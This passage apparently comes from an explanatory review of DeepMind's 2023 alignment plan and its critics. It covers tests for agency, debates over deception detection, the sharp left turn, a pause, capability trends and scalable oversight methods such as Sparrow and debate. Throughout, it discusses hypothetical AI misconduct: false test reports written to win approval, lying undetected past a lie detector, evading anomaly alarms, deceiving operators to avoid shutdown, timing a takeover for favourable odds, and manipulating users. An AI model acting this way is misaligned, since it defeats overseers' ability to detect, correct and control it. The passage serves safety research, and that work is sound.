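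A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if somebody changed the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The same goes for most reinforcement learning, where training in a changed world would produce a different policy, but the finished policy no longer adapts. Kenton and colleagues considered it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

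They also used the method to check a proposed safety measure. A system that recommends content may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. But developers would commonly build the user model from past data on real users, so the effect of recommendations on people's opinions would still influence what the system learns to recommend. The usual diagram of the problem doesn't show this influence.

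To apply the test to the coding assistant, researchers would change what a false report achieves. If the assistant stops making false reports when told that raters will see the log, and starts again when told that they won't, it is using the reports to win approval. Because a language model can learn of such a change from its prompt, it might count as an agent even though its weights are fixed. But the test relies on behaviour, so an assistant that recognised the experiment could refrain from adapting, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to help against deception.

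### Five hopes and their critics

Krakovna and Shah said that the plan rested on five "general hopes". In "AI #4", an issue of his regular AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz found this list the most worrying part of the plan. He did not expect all the hopes to be fulfilled and asked how far they were really assumptions. A member of the DeepMind team, giving only a personal view, replied that most of them were clearly true and should make people more hopeful.

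Krakovna and Shah hoped that the most harmful outcomes happen when an AI "knows" it is doing something people don't want. If so, researchers can look for this knowledge by examining the network or by having another AI point out the deception. If not, they could search every model successfully and still miss a disaster. The group's 2022 classification included such a case, in which many AI systems interact badly and no single one has to know that anything is wrong. Mowshowitz objected that the hope seemed to rely on common-sense morality as a check, and that a strong enough AI would get around this by convincing itself or its overseers. The team member answered that an AI looking for ways to do this is already doing what the team wants to detect and stop. The team member claimed that the facts are there to find, but conceded that people might not find them.

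The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this hope, but it is often harder to tell what knowledge a model had. Shah told Wiblin and Harris that when a model makes a mistake, there is no easy way to find out whether it was capable of avoiding it, so he found it hard to judge how much progress alignment experiments showed.

They also hoped that their techniques would not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because the techniques only need to work while training is in the grey area. This depends on gradual progress, because if a model could pass through the grey area before anyone caught it deceiving people, there would be no point at which to intervene. Mowshowitz asked how success in the grey area would keep anyone out of the red, and whether the authors had a pivotal act in mind. The team member had none in mind, but thought that each early example of deception people catch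 makes reaching the red area less likely. The team member also asked for objections that don't begin with a superintelligence defeating the technique.

That request is reasonable because the techniques are supposed to prevent such a system from existing. But it leaves open how much it helps to catch each instance of misbehaviour. If a company responds to a false test report by training away only the false reports it can recognise, its next model may write ones that are harder to recognise.

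Krakovna and Shah also thought that "the game is skewed in our favour" because developers can restart the search, choose exactly what data the model sees, and use interpretability techniques to examine and change its beliefs and goals. The team member told Mowshowitz that a company can do nothing like this to align its employees. Mowshowitz thought this hope was closer to correct than the others he had questioned, but he doubted that people would be able to use the advantage.

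Restarting is less likely to yield an aligned model if misaligned models are common. Suppose half of all training runs end in a deceptive model, and a detector catches 90% of these with no false alarms. If the developers restart after every alarm, the model they finally keep is deceptive about 9% of the time. If nine runs in ten end in a deceptive model, that figure rises to about 47%. The four team members who wrote the rules for restarting had themselves warned that there may be far more deceptive models than aligned ones.

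A commenter on the March post objected that the model has an advantage too, because it only has to win once. A defender of the plan replied that this shifts the odds somewhat but not very much, since people also only have to win once if they build an aligned system that ends the period of acute danger. Asked whether this amounted to a pivotal act, the defender thought it more likely that many AI systems would be able to seize control together but not individually than that there would be a single saviour or a single AI that takes over. In that case neither side would win through one system's success, so "only has to win once" would not apply.

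Another commenter asked what would stop an aligned model from becoming misaligned later. The authors replied that it would have a reason to preserve its goals, though people would have to help it generalize them correctly. Critics of the team's November 2022 post had already questioned this argument. One wrote that a system may keep its goals and still stop doing what people want, because those goals never quite matched what people wanted and the difference shows only when the system becomes more capable. Krakovna agreed that this was a significant challenge, but hoped that a model whose goal was to be helpful would ask for feedback when it met situations its old concepts did not cover.

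The team member hoped only that interpretability is "hard but not impossible", and wrote that it might be well beyond what people can achieve in the time available and still not be impossible. A hope defended this narrowly gives the plan little support, because the plan requires interpretability to work on the models that matter before those models become dangerous. Without interpretability, developers could still restart training and choose the data, but they could not inspect or edit a model's goals.

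Finally, Krakovna and Shah hoped to learn whether AI systems deceptively evade detection by the team's own techniques. Researchers can train a model against a technique, for instance by penalising the coding assistant whenever a lie detector goes off, and then check by other means whether it has stopped lying or has learned to lie undetected. In the second case, they can show the result to decision-makers. If this hope fails, developers might assume a model is honest because the detector has not gone off. Mowshowitz suspected an unstated assumption that the techniques would detect deception when it mattered. The team member replied that researchers had already done such experiments, but that there was still hope they would do them better and that this would make a difference.

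Shah told Wiblin and Harris that developers should either train against a signal of misalignment or reserve it for deciding whether to release the model. Once the assistant has learned to avoid triggering the lie detector, the company can't use the same detector as an independent test.

By the end of the exchange, the team member and Mowshowitz agreed on much of the wording, but the team member was still more optimistic about how useful and achievable it would be to exploit developers' advantages, interpret models and train against the techniques. The team member conceded that somebody with Mowshowitz's beliefs would want to move some of the effort elsewhere.

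### OpenAI's plan and AI systems that do alignment research

OpenAI also had a public plan. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed to train AI systems with human feedback, then to help people evaluate other AI systems, and finally to do alignment research. Krakovna and Shah saw the components of their own plan as similar, since both laboratories were building scalable oversight on top of RLHF. But they were less confident than OpenAI that such components would work by default, so they relied more on enablers. Leike, Schulman and Wu said that their plan underemphasised interpretability and that OpenAI was underinvesting in it.

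The laboratories differed most over automated research. Leike and his colleagues thought it would be very hard to find an alignment method that works at every level of ability. They wanted to build an AI system that does alignment research faster and better than people do, and have it help align its successors. People would mostly review the system's work, and Leike and his colleagues believed reviewing research was substantially easier than producing it. This idea was less prominent in DeepMind's plan. Krakovna and Shah mostly counted on DeepMind's capabilities teams or alignment researchers outside the company to build the tools.

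The OpenAI authors saw that their idea might fail because the least capable AI system that could really help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless it was aligned. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* also quotes Leike's March 2022 warning that a system very similar to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Day to day, empirical alignment research is much like other machine learning research, so an AI that can do one can probably do the other. Another critic complained that OpenAI had not explained how it would decide when it was safe to build a more powerful assistant. With its capability evaluations, DeepMind was at least trying to address part of that decision.

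Shah gave Wiblin and Harris a simpler reason for holding back. He was sure the time for AI assistants in alignment research would come, but in March 2023 he didn't think the models were "quite there yet". He expected other people to build assistants that take notes or suggest ideas anyway, because these make good products, and alignment researchers could just use them. Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI had written seven months earlier that their models weren't yet capable enough either, but unlike Shah, they thought it important to start ahead of time.

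By August 2026 AI systems were good enough for at least one kind of alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes AI systems that devise training methods and data to correct ten known faults, such as deception, in another model. Public benchmarks exist for all ten. The best methods significantly reduced the faults while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the automated researchers had not worked on, to audits lasting several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

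Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not help. The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because it sets the humans' one-shot methods against the best that the automated researchers found. Even so, Shah's reason for waiting soon stopped applying to work of this kind. The tools came from outside DeepMind, as he and Krakovna had expected.

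The work covered only well-characterized failures, as its title indicates. If somebody builds a benchmark of false test reports, an automated researcher can probably find training that lowers the score. But a deceptively aligned model would do well on that benchmark from the start. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research for which no such score exists. It argues that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, even if the AI agents doing it are not sabotaging the work. People and AI agents could therefore miss the same systematic errors and become confident that the next model is aligned when it is not. This contradicts OpenAI's belief that reviewing alignment research is much easier than doing it, at least for the parts without a clear measure of success.

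DeepMind's enablers depend heavily on those parts. Researchers can score a new training method for a known fault within hours or days, but to evaluate a detector of hidden goals, somebody has to judge whether it would catch a model trying to evade it. The Anthropic result gives no evidence that AI systems can make that judgement.

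## The assumption of gradual progress

The March 2023 post only implies that progress has to be gradual, by expressing the hope that the team's techniques can work while training is still in the grey area of Krakovna's map. Shah was explicit later that month, telling Wiblin that he expected AI systems to become more powerful "relatively continuously", with no single point at which everything changes.

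Shah argued that if AI abilities rise continuously, no single system determines the future. He was responding to a popular story in which AGI is the last thing humanity builds, after which its values are locked in, whether good or bad. People could also hand over jobs they know they want done, such as inventing technology, and decide for themselves what to do with the results. He was assuming that alignment succeeds. If it fails, he thought it plausible that people could lose control very quickly.

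### Gradual, slow and takeoff

Shah also expected progress to feel "crazy fast" to human intuition. Progress is gradual when each system is only a small step beyond the last, even if the steps come quickly. A laboratory that trained a slightly better model every week, for example, would be making gradual progress very quickly. Small steps mean that each new model resembles an earlier one that researchers can study, but they still need enough time to study it.

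People often confuse both ideas with takeoff, the period in which AI transforms the world. By one definition, a takeoff is hard if world output doubles within a single year without first having doubled over a four-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy has recently grown by around 3% a year. Other equally large effects, such as the death of all humans, also count.

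Shah could imagine a hard takeoff without any sudden change in how AI systems work. Their abilities might rise steadily until, between two generations of a model, AI systems begin to improve AI so effectively that each advance speeds up the next. Conversely, a model could abruptly acquire a dangerous ability while economic output barely changed, because businesses take years to adopt new technology. Economic statistics would therefore be a poor test of the assumption behind DeepMind's plan.

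### Learning from weaker systems

The plan needs gradual progress because it relies on trial and error. Pieced together from the post and the interview, the argument runs like this:

1. The problems that could lead to a catastrophe appear early, in systems too weak to cause one.
2. Researchers can test their techniques on those systems and improve the ones that fail.
3. The improvements carry over to more capable systems, including the first that could take over.

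Shah expected the testing to produce know-how rather than a technique with anything like a mathematical guarantee. Much of this know-how would never appear in a paper, such as how to instruct human raters or which trick to use when prompting one model to criticise another. A laboratory might also learn that it should put, say, five times as much effort into red-teaming as into interpretability because this had worked best before. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was an early chance to gain such experience. Shah also expected intermediate AI systems, much better than people at many things, to help with alignment research and with supervising their successors.

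It is less certain that problems will appear early. Shah described emergence as perhaps the biggest theme in machine learning over the previous year or two. Researchers make a network larger, and it suddenly has new abilities that nobody knows about until somebody thinks to test for them. He was struck by a claim that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could read a program that estimates a quantity from many random trials and roughly guess its output. If abilities like that can appear without warning, dangerous ones can too, even while a model's overall ability rises smoothly. This is one reason the team wanted capability evaluations as an early warning.

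The claim that improvements carry over needs the most support. A misaligned system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, the team rated a version of this worry, which is that there will be a "first critical try" at running a system at a dangerous level of intelligence, and alignment has to work on that try. Smaller steps don't remove the problem, because one of them still reaches that level.

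In 2023, Shah told Wiblin that basically every story of an alignment catastrophe involves a shift from people controlling the AI to people not controlling it. He brought this up while praising Redwood Research's work on anomaly detection, which would raise an alarm when a deployed model is in a situation, or is thinking in a way, very unlike anything in its training. Wiblin asked whether a capable system would wait until it had found a way around the alarm. Shah answered that thinking about how to evade the alarm might set it off, and agreed that this works only if the model had no such thoughts during training. He said that nobody had really tried the idea empirically and that it might not help at all.

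### Why Shah rejected the superintelligence test

Many critics would judge all these techniques by whether they could contain a superintelligence. Shah thought that people who learn about AI safety from online forums were especially likely to do this. They imagine being a misaligned superintelligence, find a way to defeat a proposed technique and conclude that the technique won't work. He objected that this treats the worst case as a prediction.

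He granted that the mistake is easier to make with AI than with most subjects. A hostile system more intelligent than its overseers would look for the worst case itself, and would probably find something at least as bad as anything its critics had thought of. But most alignment techniques are meant to be used before such a system exists. Developers can often apply them from the very start of training, when the network's weights are random and it isn't working against anyone.

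That argument is a good reply to someone who considers only the end of training. It helps less with the long period before then, since a model can fool a hurried rater about a software test well before it is superintelligent. A fairer test would be whether a technique works on the most capable model that could already be misaligned when developers apply it. If progress is gradual, researchers will at least have studied a similar model, though the technique can still fail.

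### The argument about a pause

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Shah argued against it on the grounds that research on real systems requires access to capable ones. He pointed out that more capable models write better criticisms of one another's answers and make it easier to build deliberate examples of misalignment for researchers to study.

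During a pause, researchers could not work with the next model, but computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving, and companies might become willing to spend more. If these factors determine when dangerous AI arrives, the pause would not delay it and would leave researchers less time with the next model before then. Shah called the resource at stake "capabilities-adjusted safety time".

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the next model is 6 months away, dangerous AGI is 60 months away, and a month of safety research with the next model or a better one is worth two months with GPT-4.

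| Invented case | Months with GPT-4 | Months with the next model or better | Total, in GPT-4 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pause | 6 | 54 | 114 |
| Six-month pause, AGI not delayed | 12 | 48 | 108 |
| Six-month pause, AGI delayed by six months | 12 | 54 | 120 |

With a delay of three months, the total is 114 again, so on these numbers the pause helps if it delays AGI by more than half the pause's length. If a month with the next model were worth three with GPT-4, the pause would have to delay AGI by more than four months to help.

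Shah claimed only that the case for proceeding without any delay was plausible. He put perhaps 20% or 30% on the view that slowing down would be bad or neutral. Overall, he favoured a worldwide slowdown if somebody could enforce it, and said that many colleagues, including some outside the safety teams, agreed. He was less sure that any company should slow down alone. In an earlier online comment, he had replied to people who thought coordination was hopeless that societies do coordinate on safety in some areas, which is why planes rarely crash.

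Wiblin also raised an argument he had heard second-hand from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that research and computing power would build up during a pause and AI would jump forward when the pause ended. Such a jump would be a serious problem for the plan, which depends on gradual progress. Shah accepted that there would be some build-up, but thought that six months' worth would be small and the delay would still be worthwhile. He found the argument convincing for a 20-year pause. He added that a pause could also have an indirect benefit, since slowing down once might make it easier to slow down again.

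### The sharp left turn

The plan's opponents expected the crucial change to be too sudden or too deep for experience with earlier models to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known version of this view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team would eventually build a system able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world largely on its own. The system would not need training in its most dangerous feats, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. Its abilities would leap forward, but its alignment would prove shallow and fail to keep up, which Soares called a "sharp left turn".

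His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave humans a taste for food and sex because both helped them pass on their genes. When people became intelligent enough to understand genes, they kept eating and having sex for pleasure rather than to spread their genes, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems pursue whatever objective the operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly, so OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. When one system then takes the sharp left turn, its ability to reason accurately carries over to the wider world but its willingness to be shut down does not, and it starts deceiving its operators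 to stay in operation.

Soares thought that abilities and goals would develop differently because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. In his view, these lessons rest on a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does, so a system tends to learn them wherever it starts, but it has no similar tendency to adopt the goals that people prefer. A system that plans well also has a reason to drop habits such as accepting shutdown, because they interfere with whatever goal it has.

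People who expected gradual progress had told Soares that before a small team could build such a system, a larger body such as a state would have a slightly weaker one and use it to prevent a takeover. He replied that humanity, the one real example, does show a sudden acceleration. With their machines, people quickly surpassed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and the weight they could carry. His critics answered that natural selection isn't a very intelligent optimiser, or that humans owed their lead to the invention of culture, which nothing inside an existing culture could repeat. Soares listed these answers but chose not to argue further, so his post contains little direct support for sudden progress.

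His view is also hard to test in advance. He said that a model's success with moral questions would not change his mind, and that he expected early models to do better and better on measures of alignment while the real problem remained. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could say only that he hoped to recognise those thresholds when he saw them. He admitted it was inconvenient that people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late. Both he and people who expect alignment to go well predict good results like OpenMind's, so those results don't count for or against his theory.

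In a follow-up, Soares went through various research proposals to explain why he thought almost nobody was working on this problem. Shah told Wiblin his best guess was that such critics believe in a core of general intelligence. On this view, early systems rely on a collection of poor mechanisms until one discovers the core, which includes really trying to gain resources and power, and changes abruptly. Scalable oversight and interpretability would then be irrelevant before the change and stop working after it. Shah said he had never really managed to pin down the disagreement, and he suspected these critics would reject his account of it.

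### What the team made of it

In August 2022, Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong broke the scenario down into three essential claims and two optional ones. The essential claims are that an AI system's abilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail as this happens, and people will be unable to intervene because they either don't notice or can't find a solution in time. The optional claims are that abilities in different domains all generalize at once, and that they do so in a discrete jump. Gradual progress would make it easier to intervene, but it doesn't rule the scenario out.

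They also suggested how a jump could happen. A system might improve steadily at many skills but lack one that limits them all, so that acquiring it would suddenly make the rest far more effective. That skill might be situational awareness, since a model that understands its place in the world can use that knowledge to plan. Or developers might give a model a memory, in which its knowledge builds up until techniques that seemed to work stop working. This could happen without any new training, so any technique that works by adjusting the model's weights would miss it.

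In November 2022, Shah joined Krakovna, Varma and Kumar in asking what to do if a sharp left turn does occur. They planned to use rules for restarting training to find a model with good goals before the transition, then rely largely on the model itself to protect those goals through it. The plan could therefore still work if an interpretability tool failed halfway through. The model would need to be able to think about its own goals before its other abilities took off, which they considered likely because predicting how one's goals might change is easier than achieving them. A model that foresaw a harmful change to its goals might refuse to adopt the new ways of thinking that would cause it.

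The four looked to human history for a precedent, as Soares had done. Human values survived the arrival of language and writing. But the four cautioned that values such as friendship and status may have lasted only because evolution continued to favour them, rather than because people deliberately preserved them. They also observed that better planning had made people more goal-directed without making them perfectly consistent. If the same is true of AI, its goals may not have to survive with perfect precision.

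All this makes a sharp left turn look survivable if the model has good goals beforehand, and one of the post's authors acknowledged, in reply to a critic, that much depended on this condition. In a later, more general reply, Krakovna described the sharp left turn as a special case of the group's own threat model, which requires an AI system with general abilities and people who fail to intervene, but no discontinuous jump. It also requires alignment techniques to fail in some way, since otherwise they would catch a deceptive model. She expected most such failures to have causes other than a fundamental inability of the techniques to cope with more powerful systems.

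Shah also responded to the analogy with evolution. He told Wiblin that it is enough to make goal misgeneralization worth considering, but that judging how likely the problem is requires looking at the details of how developers train AI. This weakens Soares's case without showing that he is wrong. A later contribution, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than abilities. It partly reconciles the two claims by considering how much an AI system acts autonomously rather than under supervision, though its author is still mostly pessimistic.

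### From continuous progress to approximate continuity

DeepMind's long April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety relied on a more carefully defined version of the assumption, called "approximate continuity". It means roughly that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. The paper reached the same conclusion as the team had in 2023, that researchers could test their approach on successive systems and discover mistaken assumptions along the way.

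The definition ties capabilities to inputs rather than to calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the research effort could multiply within months, and capabilities could rise enormously in that time without breaking the assumption. The paper allowed for such an acceleration. The assumption is therefore easier to defend than a forecast of steady yearly progress, but it does not guarantee that people will have enough time between one system and the next.

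In December 2025 Shah returned to the hardest part of the argument, telling Wiblin that at some point AI systems will go from too weak to take over to strong enough, and that safety techniques have to generalize across that point. An AI that knew where that point was could choose to do nothing suspicious before reaching it. Shah still expected to see many of the underlying problems in advance, including the difficulty of supervising work that people can't follow, and thought researchers could make progress on them early.

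He was not reassured by the good behaviour of existing models. The problems that had first worried him involve systems whose arguments and reasoning people struggle to follow, and he thought AI was not yet capable enough to pose them. Success so far was therefore not much evidence of how well alignment techniques would work later. This is consistent with his view that abilities rise gradually, but it means that experience provides little support for the third step of the argument for iteration.

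Shah said DeepMind's safety staff usually considered problems between three months and five years away and did not insist on knowing how to align a superintelligence before doing anything. If they found themselves unprepared, the options included slowing down, pausing development and talking to governments. One listener objected that Shah seemed to expect AI to change fundamentally before it became dangerous, so work on current systems might not be relevant. Another replied that Shah was keeping future problems in mind but did not yet think they were close enough to act on. This approach depends on warning signs appearing early enough and on the company being willing to stop when they do.

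### A steady index and a sudden leap

Capability measurements to late 2026 give mixed support to the assumption of gradual progress, because the trend clearly sped up once but did not jump. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch gives the best score as 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, it rose about 16 points a year.

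AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve, rose sharply within six months. The best AI system scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for Astra in September with the foundation's standard software.

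Percentages make the improvement look more sudden than it was. A system that improves steadily will score near zero on a hard test for a long time, then climb quickly through the middle of the range. As odds, the three scores are about 1 to 200, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold between July and September. Three scores from models by two companies can't establish a trend, but they can be explained without a jump, and researchers could study Opus 5, which came in between. The whole climb took only about six months, which may count as gradual but leaves little time to find a problem, develop a technique and test it on the next model.

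On the day of its release, Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, without any retraining, with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during long tasks. Krakovna and her colleagues had suggested in 2022 that something as simple as access to memory could let a model use abilities it already had, and Astra's result is a harmless example. An index that tracks models by release date can miss such changes, and an average over many tests can hide a jump in the one ability that matters.

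Even a smooth curve for every ability would not show that alignment carries over, because these tests measure what a system can do, and an honest system can earn the same score as one that is waiting for a chance to take over. Small changes in ability can also produce large changes in behaviour. Suppose a misaligned system would lose as much from a failed takeover attempt as it would gain from a successful one, and that it makes an attempt only when the odds favour it. It will behave well while its chance of success is below 50%. If that chance rises by two percentage points a month, the system may cooperate one month at 49% and try to take over the next at 51%, although it has hardly become more capable.

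Researchers can get more direct evidence by checking whether a technique developed on one model still works on a stronger one. The automated researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme did this in 2026, and their improvements held up in models up to 4.7 times larger. But those improvements addressed well-known faults in models that had no prospect of taking over, and nobody can safely run the same check on a model that could take over. In 2023, Shah wanted to try something close to it by putting an AI system in a simulated world with stand-ins for people and seeing whether it disempowered them. A system that could tell the simulation from reality might behave well there for the same reason that it behaved well in training.

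## Scalable oversight

RLHF trains a model to produce whatever its raters approve of, including things they approve of by mistake. Raters make more mistakes as the work gets harder. Anyone can tell that a reply is rude, but an expert has to read every clause of a long contract to judge whether it protects the client. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Paying experts to read every training example that closely would cost far too much.

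Scalable oversight, which DeepMind later renamed amplified oversight, tries to give raters enough help to keep up with the AI systems they rate. Shah described some simple measures to Wiblin and Harris: training raters better, telling them more clearly what to look for, and having the model criticise its own answer so that raters notice faults they would otherwise miss. DeepMind's more ambitious methods change what raters look at, or set a second AI system against the first.

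### Sparrow

Sparrow, a component of the March 2023 plan, is a chatbot that answers factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

DeepMind researchers started by breaking the question of what counts as "good" behavior into smaller questions. They wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings, and consulted a lawyer at the company about the rules on professional advice.

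Raters then read unfinished conversations and picked the best of several possible replies to each. They also did adversarial probing, in which each rater received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. Raters given a specific rule to attack found violations that others rarely thought to look for, such as giving financial advice.

The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of data. The preference model predicts which reply a rater would choose. The rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation. The researchers then used both scores to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning. When they used the preference score alone, people liked the replies better but Sparrow broke more rules.

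Sparrow could also search Google and show the rater a short excerpt from a web page beside its reply, so the rater did not have to look up the facts. The full version drafted eight replies, four with search results and four without, and sent the one with the best combined score from the two reward models.

When Sparrow gave evidence with a reply, raters judged the reply both plausible and supported by the cited excerpt 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version of Chinchilla that had only a prompt and always searched. When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

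"Supported" is a weaker standard than "true", because the rater compares the reply with a single excerpt that Sparrow's own search found, and nobody checks whether the source is reliable. Glaese and colleagues also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations and judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but they warned that anyone trying to catch it in an error could easily do so.

Splitting up the question made raters more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 when they judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged whether a conversation was harmful in general. The rule model also outperformed a general harm detector trained on the same conversations. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general detector.

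The training didn't help with some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to spare the raters distress. They also suspected that many of the people choosing between replies had never worked with the rules and unknowingly picked replies that broke them. Raters who see one conversation at a time also can't notice faults that only appear across many replies. For example, on one test of how models interpret pronouns, reinforcement learning raised the measured bias towards gender stereotypes from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 is even-handed and 1 means always following the stereotype.

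Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that their methods covered only harms that raters can detect without much help, which may be few. In their example, a user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, and four of the researchers discussed whether its replies were acceptable. One objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed. A third noticed that Sparrow had called itself clearly not male, which suggested that it had a gender. If specialists need several corrections to judge a short chat, a rater working alone will miss a lot. The researchers expected AI systems to supply such corrections eventually, and named debate as the adversarial way to do this.

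### Automated red-teaming

Adversarial testing by people is slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Sparrow's developers used a similar method to generate hostile questions, and found that adding hostile conversations from people and models to the training made Sparrow break fewer rules.

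This method can produce thousands of examples of a fault that people have trained the classifier to recognise, but it will miss a subtle factual error or false argument that neither the classifier nor its trainers can spot.

### Marking the working as well as the answer

Raters can also go wrong by looking only at the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on each reasoning step, using school math problems and a language model with 70 billion parameters.

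One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model that had received feedback only on final answers correctly gave 12, but its reason for doubling the daily total of six was that "there are 2 days in a day".

Such errors are hard to catch because checking the final answer doesn't reveal them. Uesato and colleagues therefore measured how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. In the simplest comparison, process-based feedback meant training the model to imitate solutions that people had written out in full. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

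| Feedback in training | Method of selection | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Full human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

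Feedback on answers and feedback on steps led to similarly accurate final answers. Feedback on answers needs far less human writing, but it left more wrong steps, with an error rate of 19.8% compared with 11.4% for feedback on steps. These rates are noisy because raters often disagreed. If both raters have to find a mistake, the rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8%. If one is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%.

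Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used a reward model of this kind in reinforcement learning, the share of correct answers reached through wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without anyone labelling steps for training.

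That would be very good news for oversight if it held generally, but they warned that it might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other work, a bad step can improve the result. For example, an assistant may get a higher satisfaction score by manipulating its user.

They make the same argument for process-based feedback in more capable systems. Suppose an assistant works with the same person for months and its reward is that person's total satisfaction. It can get more reward by steering the person towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. If raters instead judge each action on its own merits, a later change in the person's wishes does not affect the score of the action that caused it, so training gives the assistant no incentive to cause that change.

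Process-based feedback requires somebody who knows what a good step looks like. Engineers can train an AI system to lay out computer chips by measuring the power consumption and area of the result, even if they do not understand its choices. To judge those choices one by one, they would need detailed knowledge of chip design, and for the hardest tasks there may be nobody who knows enough to judge each step. Uesato and colleagues expected process-based feedback to need help from methods such as debate.

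### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge less capable than either decides which one won. During training, each system earns reward for winning. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

Suppose a contract has 400 clauses and a customer wants to know whether the supplier can raise the price without consent. No single clause allows it, but two clauses read together might. There are 79,800 pairs, and a lawyer who spent a minute on each would need 1,330 hours. One AI system, Alice, answers that the supplier can't raise the price. Her opponent, Bob, says it can, and quotes clause 212, which sets the price at the supplier's standard rate, and clause 7, which lets the supplier change that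 rate at any time. The judge needs to read only those two clauses to decide for Bob.

If the contract contained no such pair, Bob would have to cite clauses that don't support him, and the judge would see this by reading them. Either way, the honest side wins after a few minutes of human work, provided Bob can find the right clauses and the judge understands them.

The original theory assumed that finding them was no problem, because it gave both debaters unlimited computing power. An honest debater might then need an impossibly long time to expose a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption with what they called doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater and the judge both have to get by with limited effort. They modelled a task as a computation of $T$ steps that uses an amount of memory $S$ and sometimes has to consult human judgement. For tasks of this kind they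 proved that a debate exists with the following costs:

$$\text{honest debater: } O(T\log T), \qquad \text{verifier: } O(S\log T), \qquad \text{questions to people: } O(1)$$

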